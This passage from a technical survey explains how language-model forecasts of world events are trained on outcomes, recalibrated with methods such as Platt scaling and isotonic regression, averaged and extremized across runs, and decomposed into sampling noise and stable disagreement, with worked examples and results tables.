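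Training can also target the spread directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a correct run more if other runs agree with it, and an incorrect run more if they disagree. This makes agreement a better sign of correctness on questions with one right answer and many wrong ones. The method is less suited to yes-or-no forecasts, where all incorrect runs must give the same answer.

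### One training update on a resolved event

Most training on resolved events uses a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The program gives the model a question with news from before a cutoff date, samples several runs and scores each forecast against the outcome. Each run's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes the text of runs with positive advantages, including their reasoning, more likely, and the text of runs with negative advantages less likely.

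Suppose four runs forecast 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.49, −0.36 and −0.25, averaging −0.435. If it does not, they are −0.04, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.25, averaging −0.135.

| Forecast | Advantage if Yes | Advantage if No | Average when 30% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.205 | +0.095 | +0.005 |
| 0.3 | −0.055 | +0.045 | +0.015 |
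| 0.4 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.005 |
| 0.5 | +0.185 | −0.115 | −0.025 |

A single Yes favors the run that said 0.5, and a single No favors the run that said 0.2. Each update is therefore a poor lesson by itself. Over many events with a true probability of 0.3, however, the run that said 0.3 has the highest average advantage. For a true probability q, the average advantage of a forecast p is

average of (pⱼ − q)² over the group − (p − q)²

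so a forecast gains if it is closer to q than the group's forecasts typically are. This moves the forecasts towards the right level and also draws the runs together, since the best result is for every run to say q.

If all four runs give the same forecast, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if the forecast is far off. The training needs some random variation between runs, but it also tends to reduce that variation. A model whose runs are already nearly identical because of earlier training may therefore be slow to improve.

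### How a common adjustment causes overconfidence

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division makes forecasts overconfident, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

The four runs above are enough to see why. Their rewards vary more if the event happens (a standard deviation of 0.146) than if it does not (0.079). Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lesson from each Yes more than the lesson from each No. For events that happen 30% of the time, the average advantages of the four forecasts become +0.42, +0.29, −0.07 and −0.64, and 0.2 now beats 0.3. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that the training then favors for large groups:

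q′ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards after a Yes and after a No. With the numbers above, the target drops from 0.30 to about 0.19. As forecasts fall, the imbalance can grow and push them even lower.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated events with known probabilities. Training with the division drove forecasts to the lowest allowed value for events less likely than 50%, and to the highest for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although both versions were correct about equally often.

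Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on questions from Polymarket, many with several possible outcomes. For such questions, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes and can reach 2. With the log score as the reward, the trained model's Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, compared with 0.731 for the untrained model. The division made the forecasts too extreme but did not significantly change how often the model's favored outcome was right, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

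### Five scoring rules as rewards

All strictly proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice among them matters by training five copies of GPT-OSS-120B with different rules, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Each copy trained for 200 steps on batches of 32 questions, with eight runs per question. The 7,076 available questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and each prompt included summaries of articles from before the forecast date.

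The five scoring rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two rules from the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). For a forecast probability p, the spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta family lets the designer choose which errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The test used five runs on each of 965 other questions.

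| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 0.513 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 0.554 |
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 0.559 |

Always forecasting the base rate of 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018 and the model trained with the log reward beat it by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over a constant forecast. Calibration improved much more than discrimination. With the log reward, the ECE fell by about 60%, to near the roughly 0.03 that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance in a test of this size, while the AUC rose only from 0.725 to 0.741.

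The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often. This was appropriate for the test questions, which mostly resolved No, but the gain may not fully carry over to other questions. Only 27.0% of the training questions resolved Yes, almost the same share as in the test. A model that had only learned to expect No would therefore look better calibrated on this test, but could do badly on questions that split evenly between Yes and No.

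The differences between the rules are less certain than the gain from training, because each row of the table comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three more times each. The average AUC was 0.740 for both, so the Brier version's lead disappeared. The log version still had the lower average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, but one of the three log-trained models had an ECE of 0.063. A plausible reason for the Beta(8,8) version's poor calibration is that its reward barely penalizes errors at the low probabilities where most of these events belong.

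### Bias, information and noise

To see what the training had changed, Turtel and colleagues used the bias-information-noise model, which Satopää and colleagues published in 2021. It assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity lies behind each event and that the event happens if the quantity exceeds a threshold. The forecaster receives an imperfect signal of this quantity and turns it into a probability. The model has three parameters for each forecaster:

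- Bias (μ) is how far the signal is too high or too low on average.
- Information (γ) is how strongly the signal varies with the hidden quantity.
- Noise (δ) is the rest of the signal's variation, which has nothing to do with the outcome.

A forecaster that adds five points to every probability is biased. Adding five points to a random half of the probabilities and subtracting five from the rest introduces noise. Finding a poll that separates likely winners from likely losers adds information. The statistical model estimates how much each component contributed to the improvement in the Brier score. The table gives these contributions as percentages of the untrained language model's score, and a negative number means the component got worse.

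| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise | Cost of a small error at a true probability of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.6 d² |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 d² |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 d² |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 d² |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 0.001 d² |

Correcting bias accounted for the largest part of the improvement in four of the five models, and nearly as much as information in the fifth. This suggests that much of the training taught the models the right general level of probability for such questions. A correction fitted to finished forecasts can achieve some of the same improvement without retraining. Dai and colleagues found that their correction outperformed models fine-tuned for forecasting, and that applying it to those models improved their forecasts further.

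The log-trained model was the least noisy, with a near-certain advantage over each of the others according to the statistical model. Turtel and colleagues did not test why. One possible reason is that the log score punishes small errors more severely. If the true probability is q and a run misses it by a small amount d, the expected loss is d² under the Brier score but about

d² / (2q(1 − q))

under the log score. That is 2d² at q = 0.5 and 5.6d² at q = 0.1. The last column of the table gives the corresponding figures for all five rewards, derived from their formulas. The rewards with the heaviest penalties at low probabilities generally produced the least noise, and Beta(8,8), with almost no penalty there, produced the most.

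The explanation is still tentative because it is based on only five models, and the order of the middle three changes with the method of evaluation. Training programs also often rescale their updates, which would cancel part of the difference in severity. Reasoning length alone does not explain the pattern. The log-trained model wrote less than half as much as the Brier-trained one, but the spherical-trained model wrote less than either and was noisier than both.

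Noise in this model includes more than the spread among runs. If a language model overreacts to dramatic headlines in the same way every time, its runs will agree, but the error still counts as noise if it is unrelated to outcomes. The published scores allow a rough estimate of the spread alone. If forecasts from repeated runs are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, taking the median of five removes about 71% of the variance and so improves the Brier score by about 0.71s². The improvements were 0.0073 for the untrained model, 0.0038 for the Brier-trained one and 0.0026 for the log-trained one, which imply standard deviations of about 10, 7 and 6 percentage points.

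Training on outcomes seems to have reduced the spread by roughly a third with either reward, but the smaller spread did not cause the improvement in calibration. Taking the median of five runs of the untrained model removes most of the sampling noise, yet it lowered the model's ECE only from 0.110 to 0.107.

### Other models trained on outcomes

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in an earlier experiment, *Future-as-Label*. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that a program had written from news articles. A second model, with access to later news, determined the outcomes. They used the log score as the reward, with four runs per question. They tested the trained model on 500 similar questions and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, and also took the median of seven runs of the untrained model.

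| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, news questions | ECE, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one run | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, one run | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Training cut the expected calibration error by half or more on both sets, whereas taking the median of seven runs gave a slightly higher error than a single run. The trained model also beat an untrained model seven times its size. The improvement on Metaculus is more persuasive because the model had not trained on questions from that source.

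The training period, July 2024 to January 2025, is a weakness. Qwen3 was released in April 2025 without an official training cutoff, so its original training data may have included some of the outcomes. Lightning Rod Labs ran both this experiment and the comparison of five rewards, and it also offers the software that generated the questions.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), working independently, obtained similar gains on open-ended questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, they trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave one answer to each question and the probability that the answer was right. Rewarding accuracy alone produced a worse Brier-type score than always stating zero confidence would.

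Under the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, the trained model answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, about 40% of the time. This happened because a guess with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p². For a guess with a 5% chance, that is 0.0025, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added a second point for each correct answer, which raises the expected reward to p + p², or 0.0525 for the same guess. "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose with no loss in the Brier-type score.

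OpenForecaster had a better Brier-type score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions. Its calibration also improved on tests of general and scientific knowledge. However, training only on open-ended questions did not help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final version was also trained on 2,000 of those.

More than 40% of the program's selected questions contained the answer, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports that performance fell without careful question selection.

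The method had mixed results when Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air with newly generated questions. The model's Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one test but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. They attribute the weak result to training on a fixed set of articles, after which the model searched less when it had to find its own evidence, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast compared with 12.4 before training.

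One method trains the model to search as well as to forecast, and has it revisit each question on several dates before the outcome. Its Brier scores on two tests fell to 0.528 and 0.626. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 with much better calibration. In *FutureWorld* (2026), three open models forecast events that had not yet happened and trained on the outcomes as they arrived. Their calibration improved over successive rounds.

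Training on outcomes has seen little use in the best-known tournaments. In a 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic noted that the most successful systems had combined ordinary models with specialized searches for information. Their results therefore provide little evidence of what such training can add.

Ye and colleagues offer the best evidence on where the gain from training comes from. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several models that could not search. The trained model's articles improved every model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of articles. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, and it still scored 0.035 better with no articles.

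## Correcting and averaging forecasts

A user who can't retrain a model can still improve its forecasts after it has made them. Recalibration adjusts each forecast with a rule fitted to past outcomes, which reduces consistent errors such as overconfidence. Averaging several forecasts of the same event reduces errors that vary from one forecast to the next, such as sampling noise. Both take little compute, but a correction fitted to one kind of question can make forecasts of another kind worse.

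### Platt scaling

The most common correction, Platt scaling, works on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.90 has about 2.2, and 0.10 has about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one can multiply or shift them without producing a probability outside the range from 0 to 1. The correction is

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

where p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. To use it:

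1. Collect resolved questions with forecasts from the same model and prompt.
2. Find the slope a and the intercept b that give the lowest log penalty on those questions.
3. Convert each new forecast to log-odds, multiply by a, add b, and convert the result back to a probability.

Suppose a model is overconfident and the fit gives a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 0. A forecast of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.197. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.318, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.318)) is about 0.79. The same correction turns 0.99 into 0.94 and 0.10 into 0.21, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. A slope above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. For example, a slope of 1.73 turns 0.70 into 0.81. The intercept moves all forecasts in one direction, which helps if the model's probabilities for Yes tend to be too high.

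Platt scaling can correct forecasts that are too confident or not confident enough. If its slope is positive, it keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

Dai and colleagues used a variant that puts the probability into the formula instead of its log-odds. This variant changes some forecasts whatever the slope and intercept, so it can harm a model that is already well calibrated. This may be why it raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.061 for a model that Turtel and colleagues had trained on outcomes.

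### Isotonic regression and corrections for each source

Isotonic regression assumes only that corrected probabilities should never fall as the original forecasts rise. Suppose a model gave forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to a hundred events each, and 10, 35, 30 and 60 of them happened. The events given 60% happened less often than those given 40%, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both their combined frequency, 32.5%. The corrected forecasts are 10%, 32.5%, 32.5% and 60%. With real data, the method sorts the individual forecasts and merges neighbors until the frequencies no longer fall as the forecasts rise.

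Isotonic regression can fix errors that a single slope can't, such as forecasts that are accurate below 50% but much too high above it. But it needs more data, and if the few highest forecasts all came true, it corrects them to exactly 1, which risks an infinite log penalty. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared the two methods on 498 questions from ForecastBench, fitting each correction on all the questions except the one it was correcting. The Brier score was 0.1140 before correction, 0.1097 with isotonic regression and 0.1071 with Platt scaling.

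A single correction may not suit questions from different sources. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, found that his model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, an economic database. He kept one slope and one intercept for all nine sources and added a separate offset δₛ for each source s:

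ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b + δₛ

The fit includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets. Without it, a source whose few questions all resolved No would get an offset of minus infinity.

The offsets helped most when a model without search received the base rate for each type of question. Some of those base rates were close to 0, and forecasts near them were already right. A single correction pulled these forecasts towards the middle and brought no overall gain, but the version with offsets brought a clear gain. Neither correction made a detectable difference for Murphy's full system, which could search.

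### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling and isotonic regression apply the same correction to every 70% forecast from the same source, whatever the question. Dai and colleagues instead trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to produce a corrected forecast from both the question and the original forecast. The model outputs a mixture of five beta distributions, which are flexible curves over the range from 0 to 1. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and the width of the mixture represents the model's uncertainty about the probability.

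They trained it on 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. They needed the spread to train the width of the distribution, because outcomes alone determine only its mean. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) have standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.07, but both have a mean of 0.6, so they receive the same log penalty for a single Yes or No. Polymarket publishes prices instead of individual forecasts, so for its questions they used the variation in price over time as a substitute.

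The table gives results on their 1,614 test questions. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 1,917 earlier questions. The averages are over three runs for Claude Sonnet 4 and ten for Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Brier, Claude | ECE, Claude | AUC, Claude | Brier, Qwen | ECE, Qwen | AUC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
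| Average of several runs | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.736 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.700 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.661 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.662 |
| Learned calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.686 |

Platt scaling cut Claude's ECE by two thirds without changing its AUC. Averaging, by contrast, clearly improved ranking but had only a small effect on calibration, so it isn't a substitute for recalibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging ten runs even raised the ECE, from 0.140 to 0.153.

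The learned calibrator improved both, but its advantage over isotonic regression was small. The calibrator also depended heavily on Claude's original forecast. Its AUC fell from 0.744 to 0.650 when it had only the question.

Part of the gain from every correction came from learning that most of these events don't happen. Always forecasting the test set's low base rate would have given about the same Brier score as Qwen3-32B after Platt scaling. When the researchers lowered all the human forecasts in the training data by ten points, the calibrator's results sometimes improved.

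### Corrections on a different platform

To see whether the corrections would work elsewhere, Dai and colleagues applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi without refitting.

| Method | Brier, Qwen3-32B | ECE, Qwen3-32B | Brier, Qwen3-8B | ECE, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.251 | 0.148 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
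| Learned calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

Both standard methods made calibration worse. Platt scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, while the learned calibrator lowered it to 0.059.

The likely cause is a different mix of questions. More than half of the original questions were about politics, while more than half of the Kalshi questions were about finance. Suppose that on the first platform, events forecast at 50% happen only 25% of the time because few events there resolve Yes. The correction would then turn every 50% forecast into 25%, which would be 25 points too low on a platform where such events happen half the time. The learned calibrator can do better because it takes into account what the question is about, though the evidence is only one test on one new platform.

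Alur and colleagues were more successful at transferring a correction between sets of questions. Platt scaling fitted on an older benchmark improved their Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1104. A slope of √3 (about 1.73), taken from theoretical work rather than fitted to data, gave a better score of 0.1076. Fitting a flexible correction is risky when there are few resolved questions like the ones being forecast, and the correction always needs to be checked on questions left out of the fit.

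### Mean, median and log-odds

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take their mean. Another is to take the median, which ignores how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. Metaculus uses the median to combine forecasts from ten bots on yes-or-no questions. A third is to average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.99, the median is 0.70, the mean is 0.76 and the log-odds average is 0.88. A single very confident agent affects the log-odds average more than the mean or median, which helps if that agent found decisive evidence and hurts if it made a mistake. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so this method requires limits that keep forecasts strictly between 0 and 1.

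In practice, the choice of averaging method matters little. With ten runs per question, Alur and colleagues found Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean and 0.1138 for the median, against 0.1182 for a single run. Murphy got slightly better results from averaging log-odds than from taking the median, and found no significant difference between averaging log-odds and taking the mean.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that shows why the mean helps. For B forecasts p₁ to p_B with mean p̄, and an outcome y,

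(p̄ − y)² = (1/B) Σᵢ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/B) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the average Brier penalty of the individual forecasts, and the second is their variance. If three agents forecast 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the event happens, their average penalty is 0.117 and their variance is 0.027, so the mean forecast has a penalty of 0.09. The mean forecast's penalty is never higher than the average penalty, but it can be higher than the best agent's, as it is here, where the agent that forecast 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01.

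If the forecasts are independent runs of one model with standard deviation s, the expected penalty for the mean of K runs is

(μ − y)² + s²/K

where μ is the average the model would reach over unlimited runs. More runs shrink only the second term. Going from one run to ten removes 90% of s², so the improvement from 0.1182 to 0.1140 implies a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Most of the benefit comes early, since five runs already remove 80% of s². On a larger set of market questions, Alur and colleagues saw the same pattern, with a sharp improvement up to five runs and a modest one from five to fifteen.

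Averaging runs of different models can also cancel some of the errors in μ. Aitchison and colleagues scored 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from an open model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Their rules allowed at most three forecasts from any model, so the experiment couldn't test their conclusion that the best combination never draws all its forecasts from one model. They also chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that the choice of models can matter more than their number, although picking the most dissimilar models didn't reliably help.

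### When an average should be more extreme

If three agents each forecast 70%, every kind of average is 70%, but the right combined forecast depends on what evidence the agents have. If each starts from a 50% prior and finds an independent piece of evidence, their odds multiply under Bayes' rule. Each has odds of 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 343 to 27, a probability of about 93%. If all three read the same articles and reasoned from them in the same way, the second and third forecasts add no evidence, and the combined forecast should still be 70%.

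For a prior p₀ and independent evidence, the combined forecast is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + Σᵢ [ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

With an even prior, the prior terms are zero, so the formula averages the log-odds and multiplies by the number of agents. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment extremizing, and it is the same calculation as Platt scaling with a slope above 1. For three agents, the slope should be 1 if they share all their evidence and 3 if they share none. Treating ten runs of one model as independent would turn a unanimous 70% into 99.98%, which is absurd if they all found the same news.

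The formula also shows that forecasts should move away from the prior, which may be far from 50%. Suppose that similar events happen 20% of the time and three agents with independent evidence each say 30%. Each agent's evidence favors the event, so the combined forecast rises to 56%. Extremizing away from 50% with a slope of 3 would instead give 7%. An intercept fitted to past questions can partly prevent this error if those questions had a similar base rate.

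The agents' evidence usually overlaps in part, so the slope has to be estimated from past outcomes or set by a cautious rule. Giving each agent different material can make the evidence more independent. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, agents with separate evidence revised their forecasts more substantively and were less prone to herding than agents that all saw the same evidence.

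The slope of 1.73 that worked for Alur and colleagues makes forecasts more extreme, while the overconfident models that Dai and colleagues and Nel tested needed the opposite correction. Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge. When they asked OpenAI's o3 whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle record a month later, its reasoning put the chance of the record surviving any given week above 99%. It then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknown risks. (The Paris Olympics fell within that month, so some caution was reasonable.)

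Hedging by the model probably explains only part of why extremizing helped. Alur and colleagues extremized an average of ten runs, and averaging had already made the forecasts more moderate. Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions, which scored best with a slope of 1.72. A slope fitted to single runs may be wrong for their average, so it is safer to average first and fit the correction to the averaged forecasts.

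### From a crowd of models to a supervisor

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Schoenegger and colleagues, was an early test of averaging forecasts across models. Twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, answered questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 human participants. The models' combined forecasts were about as accurate as the human crowd's. These models are now far out of date, but the study helped make averaging a standard part of forecasting systems.

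Averaging works poorly when one agent has information the others lack. Murphy gives an example from five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four runs gave too much weight to President Trump's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico. The fifth took into account that the site uses fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw, and forecast 28%. The average was 57%, and the name did not appear.

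The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, tries to resolve such disagreements before it settles on a number:

1. Ten agents research the question separately, and each gives a probability.
2. A supervisor, which is another run of a language model, reads their reasoning and identifies where they disagree, for example about a base rate.
3. The supervisor searches for evidence on those points.
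4. It gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.
5. Platt scaling with a slope of 1.73 makes the result more extreme.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts on the 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the forecast it considers best | 0.1191 |
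| One forecast at random | 0.1182 |
| A model reads the forecasts and writes its own, without searching | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor with search | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

A model asked to judge the forecasts without new evidence did worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues found from its written reasoning that it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor with search beat the mean by only 0.0015. The complete system and the corrected mean both scored 0.1076, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything once Platt scaling is applied. When Murphy briefly tried a similar supervisor in his own system, it did worse than the mean.

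The complete system's score was slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.1110, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was less accurate than the market price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111. An average weighted about one third on the system and two thirds on the price scored 0.106. A less accurate forecaster can therefore improve an average if some of its errors differ from those of the other forecaster.

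### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, does more work in each run. After every search, the model rewrites a short summary with its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, then chooses its next search. Each run has at most ten steps. The system averages the log-odds of five runs and applies the correction with an offset for each source.

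Murphy measures accuracy with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), where BS is the Brier score. Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. He tested the system on 400 past ForecastBench questions, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. To measure what each part contributes, he changed one part at a time. The basic version used neither market prices nor recalibration.

| Change | Effect on Brier Index |
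|---|---|
| Add the market price | +3.7 |
| Use one run instead of five | −1.2 |
| Remove the written summary | −3.0 |
| Run all searches at once, before any reasoning | −3.8 |
| Remove web search | −4.6 |

On market questions, removing the summary lowered the index from 77.1 to 74.6, equivalent to raising the Brier score from 0.052 to 0.065. How the model gathered and organized evidence mattered more than averaging did. The summary's value also depends on the model. In a later version of the paper, the summary improved the index by 3.0 points with one model and 2.0 with another, but lowered it by 0.4 with a third.

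Murphy also tested whether a formula could weigh the evidence better than the model. For 80 questions, he had a model rate how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. He then used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings, much as LEAP does. The best version had a Brier score of 0.117, which was better than the prior alone (0.136) but worse than the system's usual method (0.088).

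That version worked best when Murphy multiplied the log-odds from each search by 0.35, which suggests that the ratings overstated the evidence or that successive searches often found the same information. He chose this factor using the same questions he scored the formula on, which gave the formula an advantage, but it still did worse. LEAP's better results may be partly due to its check for articles that share a source.

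## Separating sampling noise from stable disagreement

Averaging several runs reduces the sampling noise in a forecast. Learning from the disagreement among agents requires removing this noise but keeping the disagreement. Suppose three agents forecast 30%, 40% and 50%. If each agent repeats its number when the panel runs again, that suggests stable disagreement. If the first agent instead forecasts 50% and the third 30%, that suggests sampling noise. These cases look the same after a single run of each agent, so the panel has to run at least twice.

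### What makes agents differ

Agents can give different forecasts for five reasons:

- **Random sampling.** Two runs on the same input can reason differently and reach different numbers.
- **Prompt wording.** Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that four wordings of the same exam questions changed accuracy only from 83.9% to 85.3%. He also cites earlier work in which formatting alone moved accuracy by 76 points.
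- **Persona.** Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, describes a panel of seven "investment frameworks", such as a contrarian one, which all use Google's Gemini models. His company runs the platform.
- **Search results.** Agents that search separately may read different articles. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, treat noisy tools and changing environments as a separate source of uncertainty, which no examination of the model itself can measure.
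- **The underlying model.** *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports large differences between models that received the same market data and news. Two versions of Llama 4 differed more than almost any other pair, while the GPT-5 versions gave similar forecasts.

Random sampling affects nearly every panel. The table shows what else varies in four of them.

| Panel | Prompt or persona | Search results | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
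| Metaculus' own bots, five forecasts each | Same | Same | Same |
| Ten agents of Alur and colleagues | Same | Different | Same |
| Seven frameworks of Ramdowar | Different | Possibly different | Same family |
| Models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | Same | Same | Different |

A spread of 10 points in the first panel can therefore only be sampling noise, but in the second it may also arise because some agents found an article that others missed.

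### What temperature does

A higher temperature makes the random draws vary more. Suppose a model answers without reasoning first, and at T = 1 it writes 60%, 70% and 80% with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Repeated runs have a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. This falls to 5.8 at T = 0.5 and rises to 7.7 at T = 2, so quadrupling the temperature increases the noise by only a third. If the model reasons first, temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and nobody can predict the effect on the forecast.

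At a temperature of zero this model would always write 70%. This setting would not reduce the model's uncertainty about the number and, as Messing points out, only hides the variation that sampling would reveal. In practice, some noise can remain even at a temperature of zero. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attribute it to the way graphics processors run calculations in parallel and in batches.

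Many users can no longer change the temperature. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user sets a non-default temperature. Fezzi (2026) found in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't accept the setting either, and that DeepSeek's reasoning mode may ignore it. Anyone who uses these models has to measure the noise by repeating the question.

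### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates the noise from the stable part. If p is one forecast from a randomly chosen model m, then

Var(p) = Var(μₘ) + average of σₘ²

where μₘ is the average that model m would reach over unlimited runs and σₘ² is the variance of its runs. The first term is the variance between models, and the second is the variance within them.

Suppose three models each forecast the same event five times. Their averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the runs of each model have a standard deviation of 0.1. The calculation takes four steps:

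1. The variance of the three averages is (0.1² + 0² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.010. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of models, corrects for estimating their mean from the same data.
2. Each average still contains some noise, because it comes from only five runs. Sampling alone would give the averages a variance of 0.1²/5 = 0.002.
3. Subtracting this leaves 0.008 for real differences between the models, a standard deviation of about 9 points.
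4. A single forecast has a total variance of 0.008 + 0.010 = 0.018, of which 0.010, or about 56%, is noise.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses the same subtraction for tests of computer code. It calls the noise between runs "aleatoric", but in forecasting this noise is unrelated to any randomness in the event being forecast.

The subtraction can give a negative number. If the three averages had been 0.37, 0.40 and 0.43, their variance would have been 0.0009, less than the 0.002 expected from sampling alone. For a single question, it is reasonable to conclude that the panel shows no stable disagreement. An analyst who averages the estimate over many questions should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

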